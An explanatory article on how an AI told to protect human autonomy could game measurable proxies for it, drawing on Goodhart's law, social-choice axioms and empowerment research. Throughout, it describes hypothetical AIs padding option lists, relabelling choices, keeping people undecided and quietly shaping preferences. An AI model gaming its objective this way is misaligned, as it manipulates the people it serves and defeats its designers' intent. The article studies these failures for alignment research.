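# How an AI's value for human autonomy could be satisfied in distorted ways

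## What does it mean for an AI to value human autonomy and get it slightly wrong?

Autonomy means that a person governs their own life. Philosophers, doctors and lawmakers have long thought it worth protecting, and some AI researchers now propose making it one of an advanced AI system's goals, so that a system with great power over people's circumstances would still leave them in charge of their lives. Designers would have to define autonomy in a form a machine can compute, and they will probably make mistakes. A system that very skilfully pursued a slightly wrong definition could create many options nobody wants, keep choices formally available but make them meaningless, or shape people until they freely choose what it promotes.

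Nobody has built an AI that maximizes human autonomy at scale, so the evidence about such a system comes from theorems, toy models, thought experiments, and studies of current systems that affect autonomy as a side effect of pursuing other goals.

### The three parts of autonomy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires behind the act are one's own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, uses "autonomy" to cover both. Its definition includes "authenticity", meaning values and motives that do not come from manipulation or deception, and "agency", meaning the opportunity, ability and freedom to enact one's choices. Competence (understanding, planning, self-regulation) supports the two. The wider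 definition is more useful here because a powerful AI could damage people's circumstances as easily as their desires. Dividing agency into real options and effective choice among them gives autonomy three parts, the third being preferences that are the person's own.

Any of the three can fail while the other two hold. A woman in a remote town whose only employer is a cannery can choose the day shift or the night shift, and the cannery honours her choice. Her wish to do something else entirely is her own, but she lacks real options. In *Autonomy and Options*, the philosopher Steven Wall discusses a starker case from Joseph Raz, in which a man has fallen into a pit. Nobody tricked or pushed him and his mind is sound, yet he cannot lead his life on his own terms, so bad luck alone can take autonomy away.

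Suppose a pensioner can afford any of three flats and knows which she likes best. Her son, who knows her tastes well, signs the lease on that flat without asking her. If she had preferred another, he would have signed for that one instead. She gets the flat she wants, but she didn't choose it. Wall, borrowing a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, considers a person whose whole life goes this way and judges that it lacks a kind of control that matters. An AI that predicted people's wishes and fulfilled them unasked would put those people in the pensioner's position.

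Autonomy can also fail through a person's preferences. Suppose a school-leaver has offers to study law, medicine and music, and the money and information to take up any of them. For years, his father has quietly arranged for every musician the boy meets to describe a life of misery. The boy chooses law and gets to study it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a preference one's own, but most would see something wrong in this case.

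These cases are simpler than real life, and designers also have to decide which kind of autonomy an AI should value. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have, from ideal autonomy, which few people or none ever reach. An AI tasked with protecting basic autonomy would preserve a minimum, while one tasked with maximizing ideal autonomy would have almost unlimited room to remake people's lives in the name of autonomy. Wall also distinguishes a life in which someone keeps making their own decisions from a life that someone once chose autonomously, even if they chose to hand every later decision to somebody else. On the second reading, an AI could get each person's consent once and manage their life from then on. No consensus definition settles these questions for human–AI interaction, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges, and autonomy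 is also hard to assess in practice.

### Why give an AI this value

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an AI objective based on people's power to pursue goals. It avoids relying on the simpler instruction to do what people want, because people's goals change, observers cannot reliably identify them, and predictions about them stay uncertain. A system could instead protect people's ability to pursue whatever goals they might turn out to have, much as a road planner can keep routes open in every direction without knowing where each driver is going.

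Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, offer a more worrying reason. They assume an AI that knows accurately what people value, is completely honest and has no hidden aims. They argue that people could still lose control of their lives, because the AI's actions affect what people intend. Upbringing, culture and politics constantly shape human intentions, and a capable AI could shape them more strongly, but in their reading, alignment research tends to treat intentions as a fixed input to the AI. A system scored on human approval could score highly by solving the difficult problem people brought to it, or by leaving people with simpler, more predictable wants that take less work to satisfy. Mitelut and colleagues expect optimization to drift towards the second.

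People might not notice the drift. According to one influential account, people have a sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of their actions, when the brain's prediction of what a movement will do matches what the senses register. A person can use that feeling to detect that someone else moved their arm, but not that someone else supplied their goal.

Mitelut and colleagues ran a small simulation to show how options could disappear. A simulated person chooses among four actions 10,000 times, and all four are equally rewarding in the long run. Random outside influences shift how much the person values each action. Without an AI, the person keeps choosing all four at similar rates. The researchers then added an AI that recommends the action it estimates to be most valuable and also nudges that action's value, by about 1/200 of the size of the random influences. The person's choices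 then narrowed to one action. Fixing the AI's estimate of the person's values at its starting point helped only partly. A hard limit on how far the AI could move any value preserved the options, a result the researchers call trivial.

Rough arithmetic suggests why such a small nudge can prevail over random influences. Random influences mostly cancel, so 10,000 of them shift a value by something like 100 times one typical influence (the square root of 10,000). If 10,000 nudges, each a two-hundredth of a typical influence, all point the same way, they shift it by 50 times one typical influence, which is a similar amount. Each nudge also makes the next one more likely to favour the same action.

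This toy model assumes the harmful behavior, since the researchers programmed the simulated AI to change how much the person values things. The simulation supports the claim that if an AI exerts weak, steady influence, the effects can accumulate until the person loses options. It gives little support to the paper's stronger claim that AI systems which follow intent will necessarily reduce people's options this way.

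Mitelut and colleagues argue that an AI that follows people's intent may still reduce their control, even if they want to keep it, because effects on agency are hard to foresee and seldom appear in a task's description or an evaluator's judgement. They conclude that designers have to write agency in as a separate, primary goal. To measure a person's agency, they propose listing the worthwhile goals open to that person, giving each a value that reflects how good it would be and how able the person is to reach it, and adding up the values. They point out that a large gain on one goal could then offset the total loss of another, so they multiply the value of any goal that an action has made worse by a penalty factor. The AI then picks the action with the highest total of expected human approval and penalized agency, counted over everyone affected.

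The remedy is a good first example of a slightly wrong value. The penalty factor multiplies the value a goal has left after the action, so it has no effect when that value is 0. If the factor is −5 and an unreachable goal is worth 0, an action that cuts a goal's value from 10 to 4 contributes −20 to the total, while an action that makes the goal unreachable contributes 0. The AI therefore scores higher by destroying the goal than by damaging it. A factor of one half removes this reversal, but total loss still carries no extra penalty, which is the problem the factor was meant to solve. Subtracting a penalty proportional to the loss would fix this particular error.

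Mitelut and colleagues present their formula as a high-level concept. They concede that they have no way to ensure that designers define agency properly or that an AI pursues it faithfully, and that computing it perfectly for everyone may be intractable. They suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a practical substitute.

### From a value to a score

Any such substitute is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone values. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the everyday examples of measuring test scores when we care about education and counting steps when we care about health. In machine learning, the proxy is often a reward, a number that scores what the system does. Optimization is the search for a policy, a rule for what the system does in each situation, that scores well. Following earlier work, Neth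 models optimization as changing the state of the world so that the proxy rises. When the proxy concerns autonomy, optimization can change both people's circumstances and their minds.

Suppose a powerful AI runs a city. It allocates housing, runs the schools and transport, and matches people with employers, and its designers have instructed it to protect the residents' autonomy. One resident must decide what work to do next year. The designers cannot directly measure whether she governs her own life, so they instead score the AI on how many jobs are open to her, whether any rule blocks her from taking them, and how satisfied she says she is with her choice.

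Gaps between what a system is scored on and what its developers want are common today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of developers who train a language model to predict the next word when they want a product that gives accurate and helpful information. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) summarizes a classification of such gaps by Pan and colleagues (2022), which fits the city well. In misweighting, the designers list the right things but give them the wrong relative importance, for instance by letting one extra vacancy outweigh a large loss in the resident's understanding of her choices. In ontological misspecification, they use the wrong property to represent the right concept, such as whether she feels in control instead of whether she is. In a scope error, they measure the right things over too narrow a range. For example, a score that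 covers only paid work leaves out whether she could also spend the year studying or raising a child.

### How optimization breaks a proxy

An error of this kind may do little harm while the AI makes only small changes. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) analyse what happens as a proxy is optimised harder. The popular form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodharting is raising a proxy in ways that break its link with what it stood for. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

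Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form and arises from selection alone. If the proxy equals the true goal plus random noise, high scores come partly from the goal and partly from luck. Suppose the city's AI tries a thousand schemes of career advice and keeps the one whose users report the most freedom. That scheme is probably good, but its users probably also happened to be in a good mood. If quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width, a scheme that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better. Every inexact proxy has this problem, though in a case this simple the result is still an improvement.

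Extremal Goodhart can do much more damage, because the AI pushes the proxy outside the range where anyone has checked it. Among residents with between two and twenty job offers, those with more offers may well have more say over their working lives, but nobody can read a list of forty thousand. The link between offers and autonomy may always have been an approximation, with an error too small to see in ordinary cases. Or the link may change past some point, as the one between height and wind speed does above a certain layer of the atmosphere.

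In causal Goodhart, a measure really does correlate with the goal, but the AI breaks the correlation by changing the measure directly. In an ordinary city, people who often change jobs may tend to be those who are free to do so, so a statistician could use job changes as a sign of autonomy. An AI that ended every job contract after six months would increase the number of job changes without making anyone freer. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who improves test scores by altering them.

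In adversarial Goodhart, another party with its own aims exploits the measure. If the AI pays employers to widen residents' choices, an employer can advertise one warehouse job under twelve titles. The standard example, which may be legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. An AI trained on a proxy can end up in the breeders' position, because its designers have tied its goal to their measure and it may raise the measure in ways they never considered.

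### Near misses

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik uses the term "near miss" for an attempt to align an AI with human values that gets them slightly wrong, possibly with disastrous results. In one of his two thought experiments, an AI has a perfect formula for human values, but an error flips its sign, so the AI tries to create the worst world it can. In the other, people ask for as many happy creatures as possible, but the AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it fills the universe with minds that may suffer from severe depression or anxiety. Tomasik calls the first a toy example and the second perhaps slightly more realistic. He also thinks it is unclear whether near misses carry more total risk of suffering than other outcomes.

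His subject is suffering on an astronomical scale. A near miss on autonomy can leave everyone alive, safe and nominally free, and the harm lies in who runs their lives. But both problems can arise because the AI aims close to a human value. An AI indifferent to human values might have no use for people, whereas one that comes close keeps people at the centre of its work, so its errors affect them. Errors about autonomy may also be harder to catch. Minds in torment would presumably complain if they could, but a resident whose wants the AI has shaped may sincerely say she is content. Researchers disagree about whether a small error must ruin the whole outcome, and the answer depends partly on a theorem about the attributes a proxy omits.

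For the resident choosing next year's work, the error could take several forms. The AI might increase the number of her options by giving her a list of forty thousand vacancies, nearly all for jobs she would never want. It might leave her formally free to decline the job it has planned for her, when every other job pays less than her rent. Or it might shape her preferences through two years of courses, news and seemingly chance meetings that make one career look attractive, until she picks that career gladly and without pressure.

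## What happens if the system counts options?

The number of jobs open to a resident looks like the safest score for the city's designers to use. They can count jobs without deciding which ones are good, so the resident makes that judgement, and a computer can produce the count from a list of vacancies. Economists who study freedom of choice worked out long ago which assumptions lead to this measure, and many of them dislike the result.

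### Three axioms that force counting

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), Pattanaik and Xu asked how to rank sets of options by how much freedom they give someone who will pick exactly one. They assumed the ranking is transitive, meaning that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. They also assumed three axioms.

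- Indifference between no-choice situations: all sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- Strict monotonicity: a set of two options offers more freedom than a set with only one of the two.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets never changes how they compare.

Only one ranking satisfies all of this. The set with more options offers more freedom, and sets of equal size offer equal freedom.

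*Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) gives the full proof, which builds up from small sets to large ones. Four jobs are enough to show how it works, and nothing in the argument depends on what the jobs are like. By the first axiom, {nurse} and {carpenter} offer equal freedom. Independence lets us add "teacher" to both, so {nurse, teacher} equals {carpenter, teacher}. The first axiom also makes {teacher} equal to {driver}, so adding "carpenter" to both makes {carpenter, teacher} equal to {carpenter, driver}. By transitivity, {nurse, teacher} equals {carpenter, driver}, and the same steps work for any two pairs, then for sets of three, and so on. For sets of different sizes, strict monotonicity implies that {nurse, teacher} offers more freedom than {nurse}, and adding "carpenter" to both shows that a set of three ranks above a set of two.

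Pattanaik and Xu did not recommend counting options, which they call a "naive principle" in their abstract. Peragine and Romero-Medina (2001), in *On Preference, Freedom and Diversity*, report that the two economists thought the rule trivial and blamed the independence axiom, which ignores how similar the options are. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, discuss a travel example that shows the problem. Someone who can travel only by train has no choice, and neither does someone who can travel only by blue car. If a red car becomes available to both, independence requires that they still have equal freedom, even though one can now choose between a train and a car while the other can choose only the colour of the car.

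Amartya Sen blamed the other two axioms. He argued that it is absurd to say a man who may only hop home from the office on one leg has as much freedom as a man who may only walk home normally. He also argued that the second man gains no freedom worth having if he is allowed to hop as well.

The theorem is a useful warning to anyone designing a score for an AI. Each axiom looks reasonable by itself, so a designer could approve all three without noticing that together they amount to counting options.

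### What an optimizer does with a count

Suppose the resident could have either of two lists of jobs. One has five jobs she could do and live on: nurse, teacher, carpenter, bus driver and bookkeeper. The other has 5,000 entries, all for the same job packing boxes in a warehouse, made by combining 20 start times a minute apart, 25 loading bays and 10 vest colours. A system that counts options ranks the warehouse list higher. The theorem determines only the ranking, but if the designers use the count as the AI's reward, the reward for the warehouse list is a thousand times as large.

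The AI could also produce such lists easily. Adding a sixth real job takes an employer, a wage and perhaps two years of training, while adding a variant takes one more detail on a form. Every yes-or-no detail doubles the number of entries, so thirteen turn one job into 8,192. An AI with a limited budget would spend it on variants. It would even give up all five real jobs for six more vest colours at a single bay and start time.

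Bad options can inflate the score too, even if they aren't duplicates. Clearing landmines for a pound a day is quite unlike the other jobs, and it adds one to the count just as nursing does. The reason an option is missing doesn't affect the count either. Barberà and colleagues imagine a man who cannot become a footballer, either because he has a physical handicap or because he is black and the state bars black players. Many people would say he loses more freedom in the second case, but the count falls by one in both.

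These tricks raise the question of what counts as one option. *Questions about Value Lock-in, Paternalism, and Empowerment*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a person with an apple on the table. If a helper cuts it into eighths, the person has more things to pick up, but can no longer choose between a whole apple and pieces. The essay uses this example to question empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens later, but any count of options has the same problem. "Nurse" could count as one option, one per ward, or one per ward and shift. If the AI has any say in how the list is divided, it can raise its score by relabelling the options.

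Some options have no natural units to count. A resident who can work any number of hours between 20 and 21 has infinitely many options, as does one who can work any number between 10 and 40, so counting cannot distinguish the two situations. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed comparing such sets by a quantity like volume, which works for hours but requires a scale for other kinds of options.

### Grouping options that are alike

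The obvious way to handle duplicates is to drop independence and count kinds of option. In later work, Pattanaik and Xu started from a list of which pairs of options are similar. They sorted each option set into the fewest possible groups whose members are all similar to one another, then counted the groups. If all the warehouse posts count as similar, the 5,000 entries form one group, while the five real jobs still count as five.

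Someone still has to define "similar," and an optimizer can choose options that differ just enough to count as dissimilar. Suppose two warehouse shifts are similar if they start within 30 minutes of each other. The AI can then space the start times 31 minutes apart around the clock. That gives 46 shifts, no two of them similar, so the warehouse again scores higher than the five real jobs.

Bervoets and Gravel find a yes-or-no notion of similarity too crude and use degrees instead. Their method needs only comparisons, such as the judgement that walking differs from taking a train more than cycling differs from driving. From three axioms they derive a rule that ranks option sets by their two most dissimilar members. They acknowledge a weakness in this rule. If walking and the train are the most dissimilar of four ways to travel, a set with just those two ranks level with a set that also includes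 a bicycle and a car. An AI following the rule could remove every job except trapeze artist and tax inspector from the resident's options. Breaking ties by the next most dissimilar pair would help, but a tiny increase in the largest difference would still outweigh any number of ordinary jobs. Other economists avoid this problem by assigning numerical distances. But Bervoets and Gravel doubt that biologists could agree that a chimpanzee differs from a bee exactly twice as much as a trout differs from a salmon, and agreement about careers seems no more likely.

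None of these measures solves the problem of dreadful options. Measuring diversity may even make it worse, because a dreadful option like landmine clearance is very different from bookkeeping and so adds a lot of variety.

### Counting only what somebody might want

To exclude dreadful options, a measure needs some information about preferences. Jones and Sugden, whose 1982 work Barberà and colleagues summarize, asked what a reasonable person in the same position might prefer. They call an option significant if at least one such person would strictly prefer it to everything else in the set. Adding a significant option increases freedom, and adding any other option leaves it unchanged. Under this measure, the option of clearing landmines for a pound a day does not increase a person's freedom.

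Jones and Sugden also proved that these two principles conflict with the first axiom, indifference between no-choice situations. Suppose an office job is available at full pay or half pay, and every reasonable person prefers full pay. Adding the full-pay job to the half-pay job adds a significant option, so the pair offers more freedom than the half-pay job alone. Adding the half-pay job to the full-pay job adds no significant option, so the pair offers the same freedom as the full-pay job alone. But under the first axiom, the two jobs offer equal freedom when each is the only option, so the pair would have to offer both more freedom than a single job and the same amount.

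Sen would avoid this problem by dropping the first axiom. A set with one good job then offers more freedom than a set with one bad job, so the measure now depends partly on the quality of the jobs. Sugden later questioned the principle about significant options instead. Suppose the resident is torn between three careers and the AI finds a fourth that is plainly better than all of them. She is better off and her decision is now easy. But if freedom is valuable because hard choices exercise a person's judgement, she has lost some of that value, and an AI that valued freedom for this reason might hide the best job from her.

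The reasonable-person standard also works against anyone with unusual tastes. Jones and Sugden allow that the agent's own preferences may fall outside the reasonable range. If the resident wants to make her living by keeping bees on a rooftop, and no reasonable person in her position would, the AI can take that option away without lowering its score. Sen's approach, which uses her own preferences, would protect that option, but it would also give the AI a second way to raise its score, by changing what she prefers.

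Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, try to avoid naming the reasonable preferences. They call an option essential if removing it would reduce the freedom that the set offers. To compare two sets, they pool them, find the essential options in the pool, and see which set contributes more of them. The warehouse list might contribute one essential option and the list of real jobs five. But to apply this definition, the designers must already judge which removals reduce freedom, and that is much of what they wanted to learn from the measure.

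Their rule can also rank sets of options in a cycle. For example, one set might contain three poorly paid hospital posts, another a better post that makes all three pointless, and a third two unrelated jobs in gardening and teaching. The three hospital posts beat the two unrelated jobs, 3 to 2. The two unrelated jobs beat the better post, 2 to 1. The better post beats the three hospital posts, 1 to 0, because the hospital posts stop being essential once the better post is in the pool. An AI that followed the rule could rotate the resident through these sets forever and record a gain at every step. Puppe and Xu prove that the rule is transitive only when a single ordering of the options determines which ones are essential.

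Their work also shows that a measure's results depend heavily on which preferences it admits. If a reasonable person could have any preferences, including a strong wish for a green vest and a 7:12 start, every option is essential and the rule becomes counting again. If only one strict ranking is admissible, only the best option in each set matters, and removing the others would not lower the score. The useful versions lie between these extremes, and the designers must choose which preferences to admit.

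Combining the two repairs does not remove the difficulty, because the result depends on which is applied first. One of Peragine and Romero-Medina's rules first keeps only the options that come top under some preference the person might hold, which removes landmine clearance, and then counts groups of similar options. Their other rule first sorts the options into groups and then keeps the best in each, so landmine clearance remains as the best job of its kind.

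### Two recent attempts

In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2026) study procedures that turn people's stated preferences into outcomes, such as a vote or a system for assigning school places, and consider only those in which nobody gains by lying. A person's option set is everything she could bring about by stating different preferences while everyone else's stay fixed, so a listed option counts only if she can get it. To deal with duplicates, they treat two outcomes as the same if she would be indifferent between them under every preference she might have. The red car and the blue car count as one option if nobody in her position could care about colour. They call this a partial answer, and it again depends on which preferences are possible.

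Basteck and Lojkine's approach accounts for people competing for the same options, which the older theory mostly left out. If residents choose jobs in a fixed order, the first can pick any job and the last gets what remains. Basteck and Lojkine call a procedure freedom-maximizing if no alternative gives one person more freedom without giving another less. A dictatorship meets this definition, because any alternative would give the dictator less freedom. An AI serving a whole city would therefore also need a rule for how to share freedom among residents.

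Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, bring value in openly. They describe each option by its scores on several dimensions of well-being and discard any option that another one beats or matches on every dimension, so permission to hop home adds nothing. They then consider the whole region of scores at or below those of some available option, weight each point in it by how much the person values it, and add up the result:

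Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da

Here v is the person's valuation of a point, and φ sets how strongly high values count relative to low ones. Two of Fayard and colleagues' example sets show that the choice of φ can change which set ranks higher. The two scores can be read as pay and free time, with v as their sum. One set has a single job with scores (10, 3), and the other has two jobs, with (2, 10) and (5, 5). If φ is constant, the measure is the area of each region, and the two-job set scores higher, by 35 to 30. If φ squares the values, the single job scores higher, by about 1,540 to 1,476. Fayard and colleagues let φ differ between people, which is reasonable, but an AI would have to find out each person's φ or assume one.

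The measure also relies on a complete list of dimensions. If the designers include pay and free time but forget how meaningful the work is, then nursing adds nothing to the score once a bookkeeping job offers better pay and shorter hours. The AI could then eliminate every hospital nursing job without lowering the score.

Counting options appealed to the designers because it required no opinion about what makes a life good. Every fix that prevents the warehouse list gives up some of that neutrality. Similarity measures give up the least, because designers only have to decide which differences matter, but they still count dreadful options. To exclude those options, designers have to decide what is worth wanting or whose wants to consult.

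### An assistant that maximized another agent's choices

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, built a small AI system on this idea. They trained one software agent, the leader, to pursue a goal in a simple game, then froze its behavior. A second agent, the assistant, learned to help the leader without being told the goal. The assistant's reward was an estimate of how much choice the leader had.

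They estimated choice in three ways. Discrete choice is the number of situations the leader could reach within a given number of steps. Entropic choice also accounts for how likely each situation is, using entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Immediate choice measures only the spread of probabilities over the leader's next action, so it takes much less computation.

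In one grid world, the assistant learned to stand on a switch that held a door open so the leader could reach an apple on the other side. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A leader with a cooperative partner earned 94.3% of the normalized reward and had 55.3% of the maximum immediate choice, compared with 4.0% and 19.1% for a leader whose partner acted randomly. Choice therefore tracked success fairly well. An assistant trained to maximize the leader's choice also helped about as much as one trained directly on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three assistants trained on choice protected the leader better than assistants trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this was because choice gave the assistants constant feedback, whereas the leader's reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught it.

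In another grid world, the leader wanted an apple at the end of a narrow corridor and could reach it without help. When the assistant looked only a short way ahead but put enough weight on later steps, it blocked the entrance, because the leader would have fewer available moves inside the corridor. An earlier assistant, based on empowerment, also blocked the corridor at two of the three planning distances the researchers tried.

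Planning further ahead and giving enough weight to the future fixed the problem, and Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend that setting. They could tell it worked because they knew about the apple. Designers who use such a measure because they don't know what people want could not check it this way. Duplicates were also not a problem in the grid, since each situation was a position on the board and the assistant could not invent new ones.

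Immediate choice, measured as the entropy of an agent's actions, is very low for a person who knows exactly what she wants. An agent that is equally likely to take any of five actions has an entropy of about 2.3 bits, while one that takes a particular action 96% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has about 0.3 bits. An assistant could therefore raise a person's score by keeping her undecided.

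### Can extra options do harm?

So far, a useless option has at worst wasted the AI's effort. Most of the economists would not claim that it does any greater harm. Puppe and Xu call it uncontroversial that expanding someone's options can never reduce their freedom. In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky (2008) accepts this kind of reasoning for an ideally rational agent, which can ignore any option it knows to be worse, but argues that it fails for agents with limited time and willpower.

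Evaluating options takes effort, so even a well-designed computer program can do worse with more of them. People also tend to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. Someone who picks one dessert from fourteen gives up thirteen, and may enjoy it less than if there had been two. A chosen car looks worse when one rival is faster, another cheaper and a third more economical. An option can do harm even if nobody takes it. Yudkowsky imagines a computer game with a corridor, always visible, that lets players skip every challenge, and thinks it would spoil the game even for those who never use it. People also predictably make some choices badly. Yudkowsky asks whether an agent that could foresee the mistake would be kind to offer the choice, though he also says that removing all of someone's choices does not help them. An AI that is confident in its predictions could use foreseeable mistakes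 to justify removing almost any option, which makes this reasoning dangerous.

Psychologists have tested part of this argument by studying choice overload, the hypothesis that larger assortments make people less willing to choose or less satisfied with what they chose. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of virtually zero. Some experiments showed strong overload, some showed none, and in others people did better with more options, especially when they already had clear preferences. The researchers could not identify any condition that reliably produced overload. Other researchers commented on the analysis in the same journal issue, and Scheibehenne and colleagues replied, but it is good evidence against a general law that more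 choice makes people unhappy.

The near-zero average is weaker evidence that the warehouse list would be harmless, because it can hide real harm in particular settings. Experiments with ordinary assortments also provide little evidence about a list that an optimizer has padded, and satisfaction differs from control over one's life. Suppose the AI keeps the resident's five real jobs but mixes them in random order with the 5,000 warehouse entries. At half a minute per entry, reading the whole list would take her nearly 42 hours. If she gives up after 200 entries, the chance that she has seen none of the five real jobs is about 82%.

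## Is it better to measure a person's control over what happens?

Counting options goes wrong because a long list may make no difference to anyone's life. Designers could instead measure how much difference a person's actions make. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed such a measure in 2005 and named it empowerment. In this technical sense, a person's empowerment is the most information, in bits, that her actions can carry about what happens later.

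Suppose a woman stands in a hallway with four buttons, each of which opens the door to a different room. An observer who sees only where she ends up can tell which button she pressed. Narrowing four possibilities to one takes two yes-or-no answers, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If every button opens the kitchen, the observer learns nothing about which one she pressed, and her empowerment is 0 bits. If three buttons open the kitchen and one opens the garden, her empowerment is 1 bit.

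The general formula is

E(s) = max over p(a) of [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

where s is her present situation, A is her action and S′ is the situation that follows. H is entropy, so H(S′) is the observer's uncertainty about the outcome before learning what she did, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information between her actions and the outcomes. In the hallway with four rooms it is 2 − 0. Faulty wiring would lower it. If each button opened the right door 70% of the time and each wrong door 10% of the time, she would have about 0.64 bits.

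"Max over p(a)" means taking the highest result across all possible mixes of her actions. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, notes that this best mix differs from how an empowerment-driven agent behaves. A woman who goes to the garden every morning therefore has the same 2 bits as one who wanders about, and an assistant gains nothing by keeping her undecided, whereas it would if it maximized immediate choice. The formula also covers several actions in a row. If every room has four buttons of its own and no two routes end in the same place, three presses give 64 possible endings, or 6 bits.

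### Where it improves on counting

If the city's AI treats a year of packing boxes as the same outcome whatever the vest colour, the 5,000 warehouse entries all lead to a single outcome and give the resident 0 bits of control. Her five real jobs give her 2.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 5). A vacancy adds nothing if the employer would turn her down, because applying would not change her situation.

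The measure also captures what the pensioner lost when her son signed the lease. Nothing she did affected which flat she got, so she had 0 bits of control over it. Designers can also use the measure to compare ranges of options, once they decide how finely to measure them. If working time is measured to the nearest quarter of an hour, someone who can work between 20 and 21 hours has 5 possible outcomes (2.3 bits), and someone who can work between 10 and 40 has 121 (6.9 bits).

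Dreadful options are still a problem, because clearing landmines is a distinct outcome and so adds as much to empowerment as nursing does. When a person makes one choice with predictable results, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes, and *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes it in nearly those words. In that case, empowerment ranks option sets exactly as a count would, once somebody has decided which outcomes are different.

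### Assistants that try to empower people

Early work used empowerment to motivate artificial agents that had no task. In *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) instead trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment. They added an estimate of the person's empowerment, scaled by a weight they chose, to the assistant's ordinary reward for the task. They wanted to avoid guessing the person's goal, because an assistant that guesses wrong can get in the way.

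The first test of the empowerment assistant used a grid in which heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. When four blocks walled the person in at the centre, it helped them reach the goal in all 100 trials, taking 4.8 steps on average. A rival assistant tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. When it had only two candidate goals and one was right, it also succeeded every time, taking 2.6 steps on average. But it succeeded in only 55% of trials when its candidates left out the true goal, and in 50% when every square was a candidate. In the failures, it had moved a block onto the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue, so the person stayed stuck.

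Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a marked site. A software copilot shared the controls but couldn't see the site. Computing empowerment was too slow for live play, so the researchers used a rougher measure: how widely the lander's final positions varied across ten random continuations simulated from each moment. Players landed 33% of the time with a copilot trained with this measure as a bonus reward, and 17% of the time with one trained without it.

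The players also agreed more strongly that the bonus-trained copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their control higher with it (4.7 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the lander became more stable but they had less control over the side thrusters. The study is therefore good evidence that a rough empowerment bonus helps people succeed at a short, difficult task, but weaker evidence that it leaves them more in control.

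Later projects made empowerment easier to estimate. In 2024, Myers and colleagues used effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between actions and outcomes given how the person actually behaves. A neural network can learn to estimate it from examples. But without the maximum, the woman who always goes to the garden scores 0 bits because her choice was never in doubt, so an assistant can once again gain by keeping people undecided.

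In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models with a coding assistant called Empower. They took existing programs, cut each at a random point, and had a language model estimate the likelihood of the text that followed. The assistant learned to suggest the longest continuation whose estimated likelihood was high enough, and then to stop. Predictable text carries little information about how a program will develop, so a programmer has little empowerment while typing it. If the assistant types it for her, she more quickly reaches a point where her own choice matters.

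When another language model played the programmer, its success rate on contest problems was on average 192% higher with Empower than with an assistant trained on continuations whose length didn't depend on how predictable they were. In a study with 18 people, 14 said they would rather use Empower than an untrained model limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other model's. Empower also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person compared with 333. These results are encouraging, but the setting was narrow, since every problem came from programming contests and a language model had written the programs that stood in for human work during training.

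Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to assistants that infer when a person would predictably take some action, and take it automatically. In a code editor, the programmer sees each suggestion and can refuse it. If the AI acted without giving her that chance, she would be in the pensioner's position, and the AI would leave her fewer choices as it got better at predicting them.

### Which differences count

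Empowerment depends on which differences the designers count as outcomes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in the formula as a "sensor", which selects the parts of the future that the agent seeks to control. If the city's sensor records start times, vest colours and loading bays, the warehouse list again scores higher, by 12.3 bits to 2.3. Ellis and colleagues define outcomes as the later text of the program, so choosing between two names for a variable counts as influence even if the program runs the same either way.

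The original definition of empowerment measured what an agent later senses. Jacob Cannell, who defends empowerment as a goal for AI in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), points out that an agent in front of a mirror would then score very well, because it would see its every movement. Measuring the state of the world instead avoids this problem, but designers must still decide how to describe the world.

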